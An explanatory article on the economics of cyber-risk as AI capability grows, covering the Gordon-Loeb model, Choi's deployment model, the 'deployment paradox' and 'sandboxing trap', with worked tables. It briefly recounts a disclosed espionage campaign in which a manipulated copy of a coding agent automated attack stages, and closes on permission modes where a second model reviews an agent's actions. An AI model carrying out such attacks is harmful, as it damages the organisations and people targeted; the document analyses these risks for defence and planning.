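# How cyber-risk costs grow with AI capability, and how governance investment changes what is worth deploying

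## Background: capability, exposure, defence and governance

Cyber-risk costs are what an organisation spends to protect its computer systems, plus the losses it still expects from breaches. More capable AI can raise these costs because firms give stronger systems wider access and attackers get stronger tools. Researchers use economic models to work out how much a firm should spend on security, what kind of security it should spend on, and how widely it should use AI, if at all.

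A hospital might give its doctors an AI assistant that answers questions about a single database of laboratory results, then replace it with an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. The agent reads whole patient records, orders tests, changes prescriptions and submits bills to insurers. Because it can do more, it saves the doctors far more time but is also far more dangerous if an intruder takes it over. The intruder could copy every record, alter doses and stop the billing, whereas taking over the old assistant would only have let them copy laboratory results.

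Choi (2026) models a firm's AI deployment in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* and uses the term authority exposure for the data access, system reach and power to act that a deployed AI system holds. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) divide such authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and point out that ordinary access control covers only data access. A hospital, for example, can have strict rules on who reads which record and still have no rule that stops an agent from changing a prescription.

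### Two routes from capability to loss

One way capability can raise cyber-risk costs is through the hospital's own AI. Capability (θ) is how productive each deployed unit of that AI is. The most valuable uses of a more capable system tend to need more authority, so the hospital grants more, and a compromise does more damage. But the hospital could buy a much better model and still limit it to the laboratory database, which would raise capability without raising authority exposure. Choi therefore treats the link between the two as a condition that holds in firms whose controls lag behind their AI, not as a general fact about AI.

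AI can also raise a hospital's breach losses by making attackers more capable. Choi recounts that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a manipulated copy of its coding agent, Claude Code, automated major stages of the attacks. Such tools threaten even hospitals that have deployed no AI. A hospital can limit its own agent's authority, but it has no such control over attackers' capability. A rise in hospitals' breach losses would not by itself show whether the hospitals' own agents or attackers' AI caused it.

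### Probability, damage and two kinds of spending

Expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose the hospital faces a 4% chance of a successful attack in a year. If a breach of the old assistant would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $40,000. If a breach of the agent would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $400,000, even though the attackers are no better than before. If better attack tools then doubled the chance to 8%, the agent's expected loss would double to $800,000. These figures are invented, but the average healthcare breach cost $9.77 million in IBM's 2024 data, which Choi uses, compared with $4.88 million across all industries.

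Defence spending (d) pays for monitoring, detection and response, and mainly lowers the probability of a breach. Governance investment pays for access limits, data segmentation and containment. It mainly lowers loss severity (λ), which is Choi's measure of how much damage a breach does for a given deployment and authority exposure. If the pharmacy system accepts only small dose changes from the agent, and the billing system sits behind a separate barrier, an intruder who gets in can do less damage.

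A hospital can hire more monitoring staff this quarter, but its network segmentation and privilege design took years to build. Choi therefore treats loss severity as given when the firm decides how much AI to deploy.

The division is a simplification, because a response team that catches an intruder within minutes also limits the damage, and an access limit can reduce the number of ways in.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

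*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard account of how much to spend on reducing the probability of a successful attack. It models a firm that has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a website, and decides once, in a single period, how much to spend. An attack occurs with probability t. Without further spending, it succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, and a successful attack costs the firm a fixed sum. Multiplying that sum by t gives the potential loss, L, so the expected loss before any new spending is v × L.

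Spending z on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), the breach-probability function. Gordon and Loeb put three conditions on it:

- An invulnerable system stays invulnerable.
- Zero spending leaves the vulnerability at v.
- Each further dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before, and enough dollars bring it as close to zero as one likes.

The net benefit of spending is [v − S(z, v)] × L − z. It peaks where the last dollar spent cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

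−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

Beyond that point, the hospital would pay more than a dollar to avoid a dollar of loss. A larger potential loss therefore always justifies at least as much defence.

Gordon and Loeb used two families of function to get numerical results. The simpler is S = v/(az + 1)^b, where a and b measure how productive security spending is. With b = 1, the best level of spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, and it reaches 25% in their example with a = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and v = 1. This example also fits the invented hospital if every attack on it succeeds unless it spends more. The table applies their formula to the hospital's figures, but the cases are not Gordon and Loeb's own.

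| Case | Expected loss with no new spending | Best defence spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 4% × $1m = $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Agent | 4% × $10m = $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent, attacks twice as likely | 8% × $10m = $800,000 | about $183,000 | about $283,000 |
| Agent, segmentation halves the damage | 4% × $5m = $200,000 | about $41,000 | about $141,000 |

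The agent justifies spending $100,000 on extra defence, while the old assistant justifies no extra spending. Segmentation lowers both the remaining loss and the amount worth spending on defence, from a combined $300,000 to about $183,000 a year. The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to $117,000 a year for segmentation.

The other family, S = v^(az + 1), makes very vulnerable systems very expensive to protect. With the same a and L, spending is worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to justify the expense. Gordon and Loeb were not writing about AI, but this result matters for the attackers' route. If better attack tools push an old hospital system's vulnerability from 0.6 to 0.9, the formula implies that the hospital should stop paying for extra defence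 of it. The money may then be better spent on limiting what an intruder can reach from that system.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. They left open whether this held for every function that meets their conditions.

The 1/e rule holds for a large class of breach-probability functions. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, and Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, independently proved it for functions that are log-convex in spending, meaning that each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the dollar before, or by a smaller one. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which presents a version of the model where attackers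 also choose how much to invest, notes that both of Gordon and Loeb's original families of functions meet this condition.

Lelarge's proof uses the ratio r of the best spending to the expected loss that remains after it. At the optimum, one more dollar cuts the remaining loss by one dollar. Log-convexity means that earlier dollars cut it by at least as large a percentage, so the original expected loss is at least e^r times the remaining one. The best spending is therefore at most r × e^(−r) of the original loss, and this fraction is largest at r = 1, where it equals 1/e. Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If protections work independently, their effects multiply, and a sensible firm buys the most cost-effective ones first.

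Outside that class the rule can fail. Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, gave the first counterexamples, using logistic and other shapes that violate the original conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found a counterexample that satisfies them. In it, the firm can remove a threat completely for a finite sum, so the percentage cut in vulnerability per dollar grows as the firm nears full protection. Optimal spending can then come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. If the function's second derivative need not be continuous, the figure can approach 100%. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that the 37% rule does not always hold when Lelarge's assumptions fail. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*,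 argues that the original conditions should also restrict how vulnerability after spending varies with initial vulnerability.

Fixed costs are a more common exception. The original result assumes that the firm already has some security and can add to it in small steps. A fixed cost of F raises the best total spending, as a share of expected loss, by F/vL. If the hospital had to spend $50,000 on a monitoring platform before any other defence spending could help, its best total would rise from 25% to 37.5% of expected loss. This is just over the limit, but the spending would still be worth it.

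The 37% figure is a property of certain curves, and whether real security spending follows such a curve is an empirical question. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of the original families of curves describes any real system. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities of threat and vulnerability. They also assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, whereas a risk-averse firm would spend more.

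### Outside losses and clustered attacks

A 2015 extension of the model by Gordon and colleagues also counts harm to people outside the firm. According to the summary in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), counting this harm raises the socially best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected loss to those people.

Timing is another gap, since real attacks tend to come in bursts, for instance after the discovery of a new software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single period with a year in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. The modelled firm can change its spending at any moment, and its protection wears out over time. The researchers chose parameters that give about 60 attacks a year,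 a 65% chance that each succeeds without new spending, and an average loss of $10,000 per breach. Expected losses over the year were about $395,000 with no new spending and $142,000 under the best adaptive plan.

The adaptive plan beat the best constant rate of spending by up to 15% in net benefit when the firm began with little protection, and by 2.6% when it began with a lot. Hardly any of that advantage came from reacting to bursts of attacks. Callegaro and colleagues also tested a plan that ignored clustering but assumed the right average number of attacks and varied its spending over the year. For a firm with no accumulated protection, the adaptive plan beat this one by only 0.04% to 0.6%. Against a plan that assumed 27 attacks a year instead of 61, the advantage was 7.6% to 11.4%. These results suggest that a hospital worried about attackers' AI would benefit more from estimating how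 often attacks will come than from modelling how they cluster. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the firm cares only about average losses and that a breach during a burst costs no more than any other.

### When the choice of technology changes the risk

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm chooses only how much to spend on security, and its starting vulnerability and potential loss, L, are taken as given. Farrow (2016), in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, credits Gordon and Loeb with significant insight from separating information sets from the rest of the firm's economic activity. But this separation leaves out a hospital's choice of AI system. The hospital's potential loss rose tenfold because it bought the agent. In the model, that rise would appear only as a new value of L, with no account of what caused it or whether the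 agent was worth buying.

Standard models of technology adoption, by contrast, include the choice of technology but leave out the effect of capability on breach losses. They predict that firms deploy better AI at least as widely as the AI it replaces, because each use becomes more valuable and costs no more. Choi attributes this prediction to work by Acemoglu and Restrepo and by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.

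Choi's model drops the assumption that technology does not affect risk. The firm jointly chooses its defence spending and its deployment (α), an index of how widely it uses AI across its work. Wider deployment gives attackers more entry points and lets a breach spread further, and higher capability increases the damage through authority exposure.

Choi sets the probability of a breach at α/(α + d). For a fixed deployment, this is the simpler Gordon-Loeb family with v = 1, b = 1 and a = 1/α, so the 25% ceiling on defence spending also applies to Choi's firm. Choi does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from comparing the two formulas. The models differ when deployment can change, because a falls as α rises and every dollar of defence then buys less protection. In Choi's main model, attackers do not react to these changes and their AI capability stays constant, so its results cover only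 the risk that arises through the firm's own AI.

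## How the security burden grows with capability

Choi's model rests on one equation for the profit that a firm makes from AI:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The terms are, in order, the value of the AI, the cost of integrating it into the firm's work, the expected loss from breaches, and defence spending (d). The firm chooses deployment (α) and defence spending to maximise profit, taking capability (θ), organisational readiness (μ) and loss severity (λ) as given. All of these are index numbers rather than dollars, so the model can show how costs change relative to each other but cannot forecast a firm's security budget.

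### The terms of the equation

For a bank that uses an AI agent to process loan applications, each unit of deployment is worth θ + μ. A better model raises θ. Organisational readiness (μ) covers the gains from redesigned work and training, such as teaching loan officers when to overrule the agent.

Integration costs α²/2, so each unit of deployment costs more than the one before: 0.5 for the first, 1.5 for the second and 2.5 for the third. The bank might start with simple personal loans and only later add business loans that several departments have to coordinate. With no cyber risk, it would widen deployment until the marginal cost of integration, α, equalled the value, θ + μ, so its deployment would be θ + μ.

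The breach probability, α/(α + d), comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Choi's version replaces the attackers' effort with deployment, because deployment gives attackers more ways in. If defence spending equals deployment, the probability is one half. If the bank then doubles only deployment, the probability rises to two thirds, but if it doubles both, the probability stays at one half.

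A breach does damage of λαθ, which rises with deployment because a breach spreads further when the bank deploys more AI. Capability is in this term only because Choi assumes that authority exposure rises one for one with capability (an authority elasticity, γ, of 1). If the bank's next agent is twice as capable, the bank gives it twice the authority, and a breach does twice the damage at the same deployment. The growth of the security burden depends on this assumption. There is no direct evidence for it, and Choi notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI systems at each level of capability.

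### Optimal defence

For any given deployment, the best defence follows from the same condition as in the Gordon-Loeb model: the last unit spent lowers the expected loss by one unit. The expected loss is λα²θ/(α + d), and one more unit of defence lowers it by

λα²θ/(α + d)²

With no defence at all, d is zero and this expression equals λθ. If λθ is at most 1, even the first unit of defence saves no more than it costs, so the bank should spend nothing. If λθ is above 1, the bank should spend until the expression has fallen to 1. That happens when α + d = α√(λθ), which gives

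d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The square root appears because the returns to defence fall quickly. *Investing in Cybersecurity* has an example with a curve of the same shape. A hypothetical appliance maker has a database worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. The first $1 million of defence saves it $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth only $1 million, so it stops there. Choi's rule gives almost the same answer. With λθ = 20, the best spending is √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million, if the company can spend fractions of a million.

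At the optimal defence spending, the breach probability α/(α + d) is 1/√(λθ) for a firm that defends its AI and 1 for a firm that does not.

Choi's model covers only the extra exposure that AI creates, and the bank's ordinary security stays in place. Choi interprets the probability of a breach as the share of this extra exposure that the firm leaves undefended, so a value of 1 does not mean that a breach is certain. It means that the bank spends nothing specifically on protecting its AI, because a breach of the agent would do too little harm to justify the expense.

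Under this interpretation, λ should depend on how often breaches occur as well as on what they cost. In the model, a bank with no AI-specific defence has an expected loss of 1 × λαθ. If a breach is not certain, λαθ must already be an average that includes years without a breach.

### Choosing a value for loss severity

Choi's values for λ depend on breach cost alone. Choi divides each industry's average breach cost in IBM's 2024 data by the global average, which gives 0.71 for retail, 1.14 for industrial firms, 1.25 for financial services and 2.00 for healthcare.

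The figure for financial services has barely changed since. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) gives a financial sector average of $6.3 million, a ratio of 1.26. Healthcare's average, by contrast, fell from $9.77 million to $6.6 million, which would lower its λ from 2.00 to about 1.3.

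Accounting for frequency would also change how the industries rank. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimates the chance that a typical firm has a security incident within a year at 11.2% in manufacturing, 9.1% in healthcare, 7.3% in retail and 6.8% in finance. Multiplying IBM's 2024 costs by these chances puts industrial firms above financial services. The Cyentia figures cover all incidents, not just those involving AI, so they do not give a better λ, but they are a reason to treat 1.25 as illustrative rather than as an estimate for banks.

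### From proportional to slower growth

The security burden is defence spending plus remaining expected loss, per unit of deployment. While λθ is at most 1, the bank has no AI-specific defence and the burden is simply λθ. It grows in proportion to capability. Above that point the bank spends √(λθ) − 1 per unit of deployment on defence and still expects to lose √(λθ), so the burden is

2√(λθ) − 1

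Both formulas give a burden of 1 when λθ = 1, so the burden does not jump when the bank starts to defend its AI. The table shows the results for the bank with λ = 1.25. Every figure except the breach probability is per unit of deployment.

| Capability (θ) | Expected loss with no defence | Best defence spending | Remaining expected loss | Security burden | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
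| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.16 | 0.63 |
| 3.2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.24 | 2.24 | 3.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 10.00 | 2.16 | 3.16 | 5.32 | 0.32 |

Doubling capability from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the burden. Doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the burden by 61%, and doubling it again to 8 raises the burden by a further 53%. At very high capability, each doubling would raise the burden by about 41%, because the burden is then almost exactly proportional to the square root of capability.

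The slowdown comes mostly from having some defence rather than from adjusting it precisely. If the bank upgraded from capability 2 to 4 but kept spending 0.58 per unit of deployment on defence, its burden would be 3.74, compared with 3.47 if it adjusted its spending and 5 if it had no defence. Choi does not make this comparison, but it follows from the equation.

The best defence budget, as a share of the undefended loss, is (√(λθ) − 1)/λθ. This share peaks at 25% when λθ = 4, which for the bank means a capability of 3.2. Beyond that, the bank spends more on defence with each upgrade, but the share falls, to about 22% at capability 8. A bank that fixed its defence budget at a quarter of the undefended loss would therefore overspend at every capability except 3.2.

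Defence makes up a growing share of the security burden as capability rises, from 27% at capability 2 to 41% at capability 8. This share can never reach half, because the remaining loss per unit of deployment always exceeds defence spending by exactly 1.

Three of Choi's simplifications affect these numbers:

- Readiness adds no damage in the main model. But redesigning work around an agent often means connecting it to more systems. In an appendix, Choi lets a fraction ω of readiness count towards authority exposure, so that damage becomes λα(θ + ωμ). With μ = 2 and ω = 0.5, the bank's burden would be 2.87 at capability 2 and 4.00 at capability 4. It is higher at both levels but rises by only 39%, because part of the exposure no longer depends on capability.
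- As in the Gordon-Loeb model, the firm is not risk-averse. Risk aversion would raise the burden at every level of capability.
- AI does not help with defence. IBM reports that breaches cost organisations with extensive AI and automation in their security $1.93 million less than those with none. The two groups probably differ in other ways too. But if AI causes even part of that saving, the burden grows more slowly than in the table.

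### Fewer breaches, higher costs

When the bank doubles its capability from 2 to 4, its breach probability falls by 29%, from 0.63 to 0.45, while its security burden rises by 61%. The probability falls because a breach would do more damage, which justifies more defence for each unit of deployment. The bank also increases its defence in proportion to deployment, so wider deployment does not raise the probability. A board that judged the security burden by the number of breaches would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

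Comparing firms by breach probability is just as misleading. At capability 2, Choi's retailer has a breach probability of 0.84 and a security burden of about 1.4, while the healthcare firm has a breach probability of 0.50 and a burden of 3. The healthcare firm has more to lose, so it defends itself more heavily, which lowers its breach probability.

Insurance data show that costs can change in ways that claim counts don't reflect. In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), claims from US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion fell from 15.16 to 9.95 per 100 policies between 2024 and 2025, while the average cost of a claim doubled from $2.22 million to $4.43 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total cost per 100 policies of about $34 million in 2024 and $44 million in 2025, a 31% increase despite a third fewer claims. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, the number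 of claims hardly changed, at a little over one per 100 policies, but the average cost fell from about $215,000 to $142,000.

This illustrates the arithmetic but does not test Choi's model. Chubb attributes the rise in cost to business interruption and litigation, and its figures show no link between the rise and the authority that companies gave their AI.

The longer record fits the model less well. Cyentia Institute finds that the median loss from an incident rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million between 2008 and 2024. Over the same period, the yearly chance of an incident fell among corporations with more than $100 billion in revenue, as it would for a firm that kept strengthening its defence. Cyentia suggests larger security budgets as one of several explanations, though its data cannot confirm any of them. For a typical firm, however, the chance rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. In Choi's model,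 greater capability never raises the breach probability of a firm that defends itself optimally, so something else must explain this rise, such as better attackers or too little defence. Firms also did not use AI agents for most of the period.

### The total bill and the deployment gap

The security burden is a cost per unit, so the total bill also depends on how much AI the bank deploys. After paying the burden, the bank keeps θ + μ minus the burden on each unit of deployment, before integration costs. It widens deployment until integrating slightly more AI would cost that much. For a bank that defends its AI, the best deployment is therefore

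α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The next table gives the results for λ = 1.25 and μ = 2. Choi reports the deployment figures, and the rest follow from the formulas.

| | Capability 2 | Capability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment with no cyber risk | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Deployment with cyber risk | 1.84 | 2.53 |
| Defence spending | 1.07 | 3.12 |
| Remaining expected loss | 2.91 | 5.65 |
| Total security bill | 3.97 | 8.78 |
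| Profit with no cyber risk | 8.00 | 18.00 |
| Profit with cyber risk | 1.69 | 3.20 |

The total security bill more than doubles, because the burden per unit of deployment rises 61% and the bank deploys 38% more. But profit also nearly doubles, so a fast-growing security bill does not by itself mean the bank should have kept the old agent.

Choi calls the gap between deployment with and without cyber risk the security discount. It is 2.16 at capability 2 and 3.47 at capability 4. The discount equals the security burden because Choi sets integration costs at α²/2, so each unit of burden lowers the best deployment by one unit. If integration costs rose more steeply, the same burden would reduce deployment by less. The discount grows with capability and loss severity. At capability 2 the bank deploys 54% less AI than it would with no cyber risk, and at capability 4 it deploys 58% less.

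Organisational readiness does not change the size of the gap, but it makes the gap less important. If the bank raised μ from 2 to 5 while staying at capability 2, it would deploy 4.84 instead of 7, a shortfall of 31%. Its total security bill would rise from 3.97 to 10.46 only because it had found more uses for the agent, while its AI and controls stayed the same. Total security spending is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a firm's AI is, unless one also knows how widely the firm uses it.

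Cyber risk also costs the bank more than the security bill. At capability 2, it lowers profit by 6.31, from 8.00 to 1.69. The security bill accounts for 3.97 of this, and the other 2.34 is profit the bank would have made from AI it decided not to deploy. This forgone profit grows even faster than the bill, reaching 6.03 at capability 4, and it would not appear in any security budget or breach statistic.

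## Why a firm may deploy a more capable system less widely

When the bank raised its AI's capability from 2 to 4, it also deployed more AI. But for some firms, the same equation shows that the most profitable choice after an upgrade is to use AI in fewer parts of the business. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

### The turning point

The best deployment is the value of each unit minus the security burden:

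α = θ + μ − burden

Each extra unit of capability adds 1 to the value, but the amount it adds to the burden depends on whether the firm defends its AI. If the firm has no AI-specific defence, the burden is λθ, so each unit adds λ. If it defends its AI, the burden is 2√(λθ) − 1, which grows at a rate of √(λ/θ) per unit. The firm deploys a more capable system less widely whenever the burden grows by more than 1 per unit of capability.

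If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as capability rises. If λ is above 1, deployment falls from the start. It drops by λ − 1 for each unit of capability until capability, θ, reaches 1/λ, where defence becomes worthwhile. It then falls more slowly until θ = λ, where another unit of capability adds a burden of exactly 1. Deployment reaches its minimum there, at μ + 1 − λ, and rises as capability increases further.

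The table compares a hospital (λ = 2, Choi's value for healthcare) with a retailer (λ = 0.71), both with μ = 2. Choi reports the deployment figures, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Capability (θ) | Hospital's value per unit | Hospital's burden per unit | Extra burden from more capability | Hospital's deployment | Retailer's deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
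| 1 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.29 |
| 1.5 | 3.50 | 2.46 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.66 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 5.32 | 0.63 | 1.68 | 4.23 |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the hospital's value per unit rises by 1.5 but its burden rises by 2, so it deploys a third less AI. As capability rises from 2 to 5, the value rises by 3 and the burden by only 2.32, so deployment recovers.

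The hospital's burden grows more and more slowly over the whole table as AI improves, so the paradox does not come from an accelerating security cost. Deployment falls at first because a burden whose growth is slowing can still grow faster than the value does. An accelerating cost would instead make deployment rise at first and fall later.

The paradox also differs from the security discount, which every firm in the model faces. At capability 2, the retailer deploys 2.62 instead of 4, but it still deploys more as capability increases, so it does not face the paradox.

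None of this shows which real firms are affected, because capability and loss severity are only index numbers. They can't be used to tell whether today's systems are below or above a hospital's turning point. Choi accepts that each threshold's position depends on the choice of scale, and bases the argument on there being a range where deployment falls as capability rises, wherever that range lies.

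### Why the fall needs readiness

Readiness (μ) does not move the turning point, which is always at θ = λ, so Choi treats readiness as something that raises or lowers the whole deployment path. But the formulas also imply that the path would have no falling part without readiness, which Choi does not discuss.

At capability 2, each unit of AI the hospital deploys brings a gain of 2 from capability and a burden of 3. With only these two effects, the hospital would lose 1 on every unit and deploy nothing. It deploys some AI because each unit also brings a readiness gain of 2, which does not depend on capability. Each improvement in capability up to the turning point leaves less of that gain. If μ were zero, a firm with λ above 1 would deploy no AI until capability was well past the turning point, and would then deploy more with each improvement.

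The paradox therefore depends on a benefit from deploying AI that does not grow with the AI's quality. For example, a hospital that standardises its discharge letters so that software can draft them benefits whichever model does the drafting. But taken literally, the equation gives the hospital a profit of 2.00 from AI with no capability, which is more than it earns from any other system with a capability below about 5.8. This is hard to believe, since the hospital could standardise its letters without buying AI.

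Readiness may instead multiply capability, because trained staff get more out of a better model. Suppose each unit of AI were worth θ(1 + m), where m is the proportional gain from readiness, and the rest of Choi's equation stayed the same. Better AI would then never make a firm cut back. A firm with λ below 1 + m would deploy more with every improvement, while a firm with a higher λ would deploy nothing until AI became worth using and then expand steadily. Choi tests a version in which readiness adds to breach damage, but not this one.

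### Keeping the old system

So far the firm has had to take whatever capability it is given. Choi also considers a firm that can choose between an old system and a new one.

At the best deployment, each unit of AI is worth α after the security burden, so all the units together are worth α². Integration costs take half of that, which leaves a profit of

α²/2

The firm should therefore choose whichever system it would deploy more widely. With its old system at capability 0.5, the hospital deploys 1.50 and earns 1.13. With a new system at capability 2, it would deploy 1.00 and earn 0.50, so it should keep the old one.

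Past the turning point, better systems are more profitable again, but they first have to make up the lost ground. For firms that defend their AI, Choi shows that an upgrade from θ₁ to θ₂ pays only if

√θ₁ + √θ₂ > 2√λ

The formula also holds for the hospital's old system, which lies exactly at the point where defence starts to pay. It gives a threshold of 4.5, so a new system must be more than nine times as capable as the old one before the hospital should buy it. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap, in which a firm rationally keeps an old system because a better one would earn less under the firm's present controls.

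The bank, with λ = 1.25, can still be in the trap after the paradox has ended. Its turning point is at capability 1.25, so at capability 2 it would deploy a slightly better system more widely. But its profit at capability 2 is 1.69, less than the 1.76 it would earn from an old system at 0.5. By the same formulas, it should upgrade from the old system only if the new one's capability is above about 2.2. Choi's retailer and industrial firm would both upgrade from 0.5 to 2.

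These thresholds are sensitive to loss severity. If the hospital's λ were 1.3, roughly what IBM's 2026 figures imply for healthcare, it would upgrade at a capability of about 2.3 instead of 4.5. Its deployment would fall by 8%, from 1.85 to 1.70, rather than by a third.

The firm in Choi's model decides alone and pays nothing for the new system. A purchase price would raise the thresholds. Choi notes that competition could have the opposite effect. If rivals improve their controls and adopt better AI, a firm may have to follow, even though it would earn more if nobody upgraded.

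### Fewer uses can still mean more work done by AI

Deployment measures how widely a firm uses AI, not how much the AI accomplishes. Capability multiplied by deployment, θα, is a rough measure of what the AI accomplishes. Choi does not calculate this product, but it changes how one might interpret the paradox.

As the capability of the hospital's AI rises from 0.5 to 2, deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 while θα rises from 0.75 to 2.00. The hospital might stop using AI for billing and prescribing but get far more work from the AI that reads its scans. With μ = 2, θα rises with every improvement in capability if λ is below about 2.67. Values of λ between about 2.67 and 3 are the only ones for which θα falls over part of the capability range while the hospital still deploys some AI at every level.

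A survey that counted the departments using AI would therefore show a decline at the hospital, even though a measure of completed tasks would show growth. The hospital's profit still falls from 1.13 to 0.50 over the same range, because the burden grows by more than the value the AI adds.

### A similar result for a whole economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a related conclusion about society as a whole. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but the longer nothing goes wrong, the safer it seems. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

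Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster is proportional to the new technology's productivity and at least as large as what the technology produces. Under these assumptions, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster more harmful. It also strengthens the case for waiting, because a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits that come later. The result can fail early on, when faster growth mainly widens the new technology's lead over the old one, but it holds after a certain date.

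The size of the damage plays much the same role here as λ does in Choi's model. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can justify faster adoption if a sector's damage is smaller than its output, which makes the technology worth using even after a disaster. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits the opposite result, that faster growth calls for slower adoption, to large damages.

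The two models only partly support each other. Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on irreversible choices and on learning over time, and Choi's model has neither. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society still adopts more of the technology as its fears fade, while Choi's hospital cuts back. Both models assume that damage grows in step with productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that the harm comes from misuse of the technology's abilities, as when better AI produces more effective disinformation. In Choi's model, the harm comes from the authority that a firm gives its AI, and the firm may be able to limit that authority.

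### Running the better model with the old permissions

Suppose the hospital buys the new model but lets it read and change only what the old one could, and keeps its deployment and defence the same. If the new model does the old work at least as well, costs no more and is no more dangerous with the same permissions, the hospital earns at least as much as before, and it may earn more with a different arrangement. So if a firm can choose authority separately from capability, better AI cannot lower its profit. Deployment cannot fall either, because in Choi's model profit is half the square of deployment.

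Choi accepts much of this. The paradox disappears if authority exposure does not rise with capability (an authority elasticity of 0), and Choi says firms can achieve this by giving AI only the access each task requires. The counterargument is that the most valuable uses need more authority. An agent that is not allowed to change prescriptions cannot save doctors the time they spend changing them, however capable it is.

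How well this reply defends the paradox depends on how much of a better model's extra value the firm would still get under the old permissions. The next table uses Choi's equation to work this out for the hospital (λ = 2, μ = 2), which can give its new system either the same authority as the old one or more.

| System and permissions | Deployment | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (capability 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.13 |
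| New system (capability 2), wider authority | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New system, old permissions, none of the extra capability usable | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| New system, old permissions, half of it usable | 2.25 | 2.53 |
| New system, old permissions, all of it usable | 3.00 | 4.50 |

If the extra capability is worthless without more authority, the hospital gains nothing from the new model until capability passes 4.5, when it should grant the wider authority. This is the same threshold as in the upgrade decision, but the trap is milder here because better AI does the hospital no harm before that point. If half the extra capability is usable without more authority, the hospital gains from the upgrade at once and should not widen the agent's authority until capability reaches 24.5. A firm should therefore keep a model's access limited for longer when the model can do more with that limited access.

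Choi also expects firms in the falling range to shift towards low-authority uses while their total deployment still declines, but gives no equations for this. A simple version of the argument gives a weaker result. Suppose the hospital has two kinds of use with separate integration costs: prescribing, where authority grows with capability, and summarising records, where it stays fixed. Each unit of capability then adds one unit of deployment to summarising, which offsets some or all of the loss in prescribing. Total deployment falls only if λ is above 2, which is not the case in any of Choi's four industries.

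In Claude Code, a company can choose the model and its permissions separately. According to Anthropic, the software around the model enforces the permission rules, not the model itself, so a company can switch to a better model and keep every rule it had. However, the default permissions depend on the model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an auto mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions before they run. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in this mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Older models do not support it, and their sessions start in a manual mode that prompts the user before most edits, commands and network requests. A company that replaces an old model with a new one and changes nothing else may therefore unknowingly give its agent more freedom to act.

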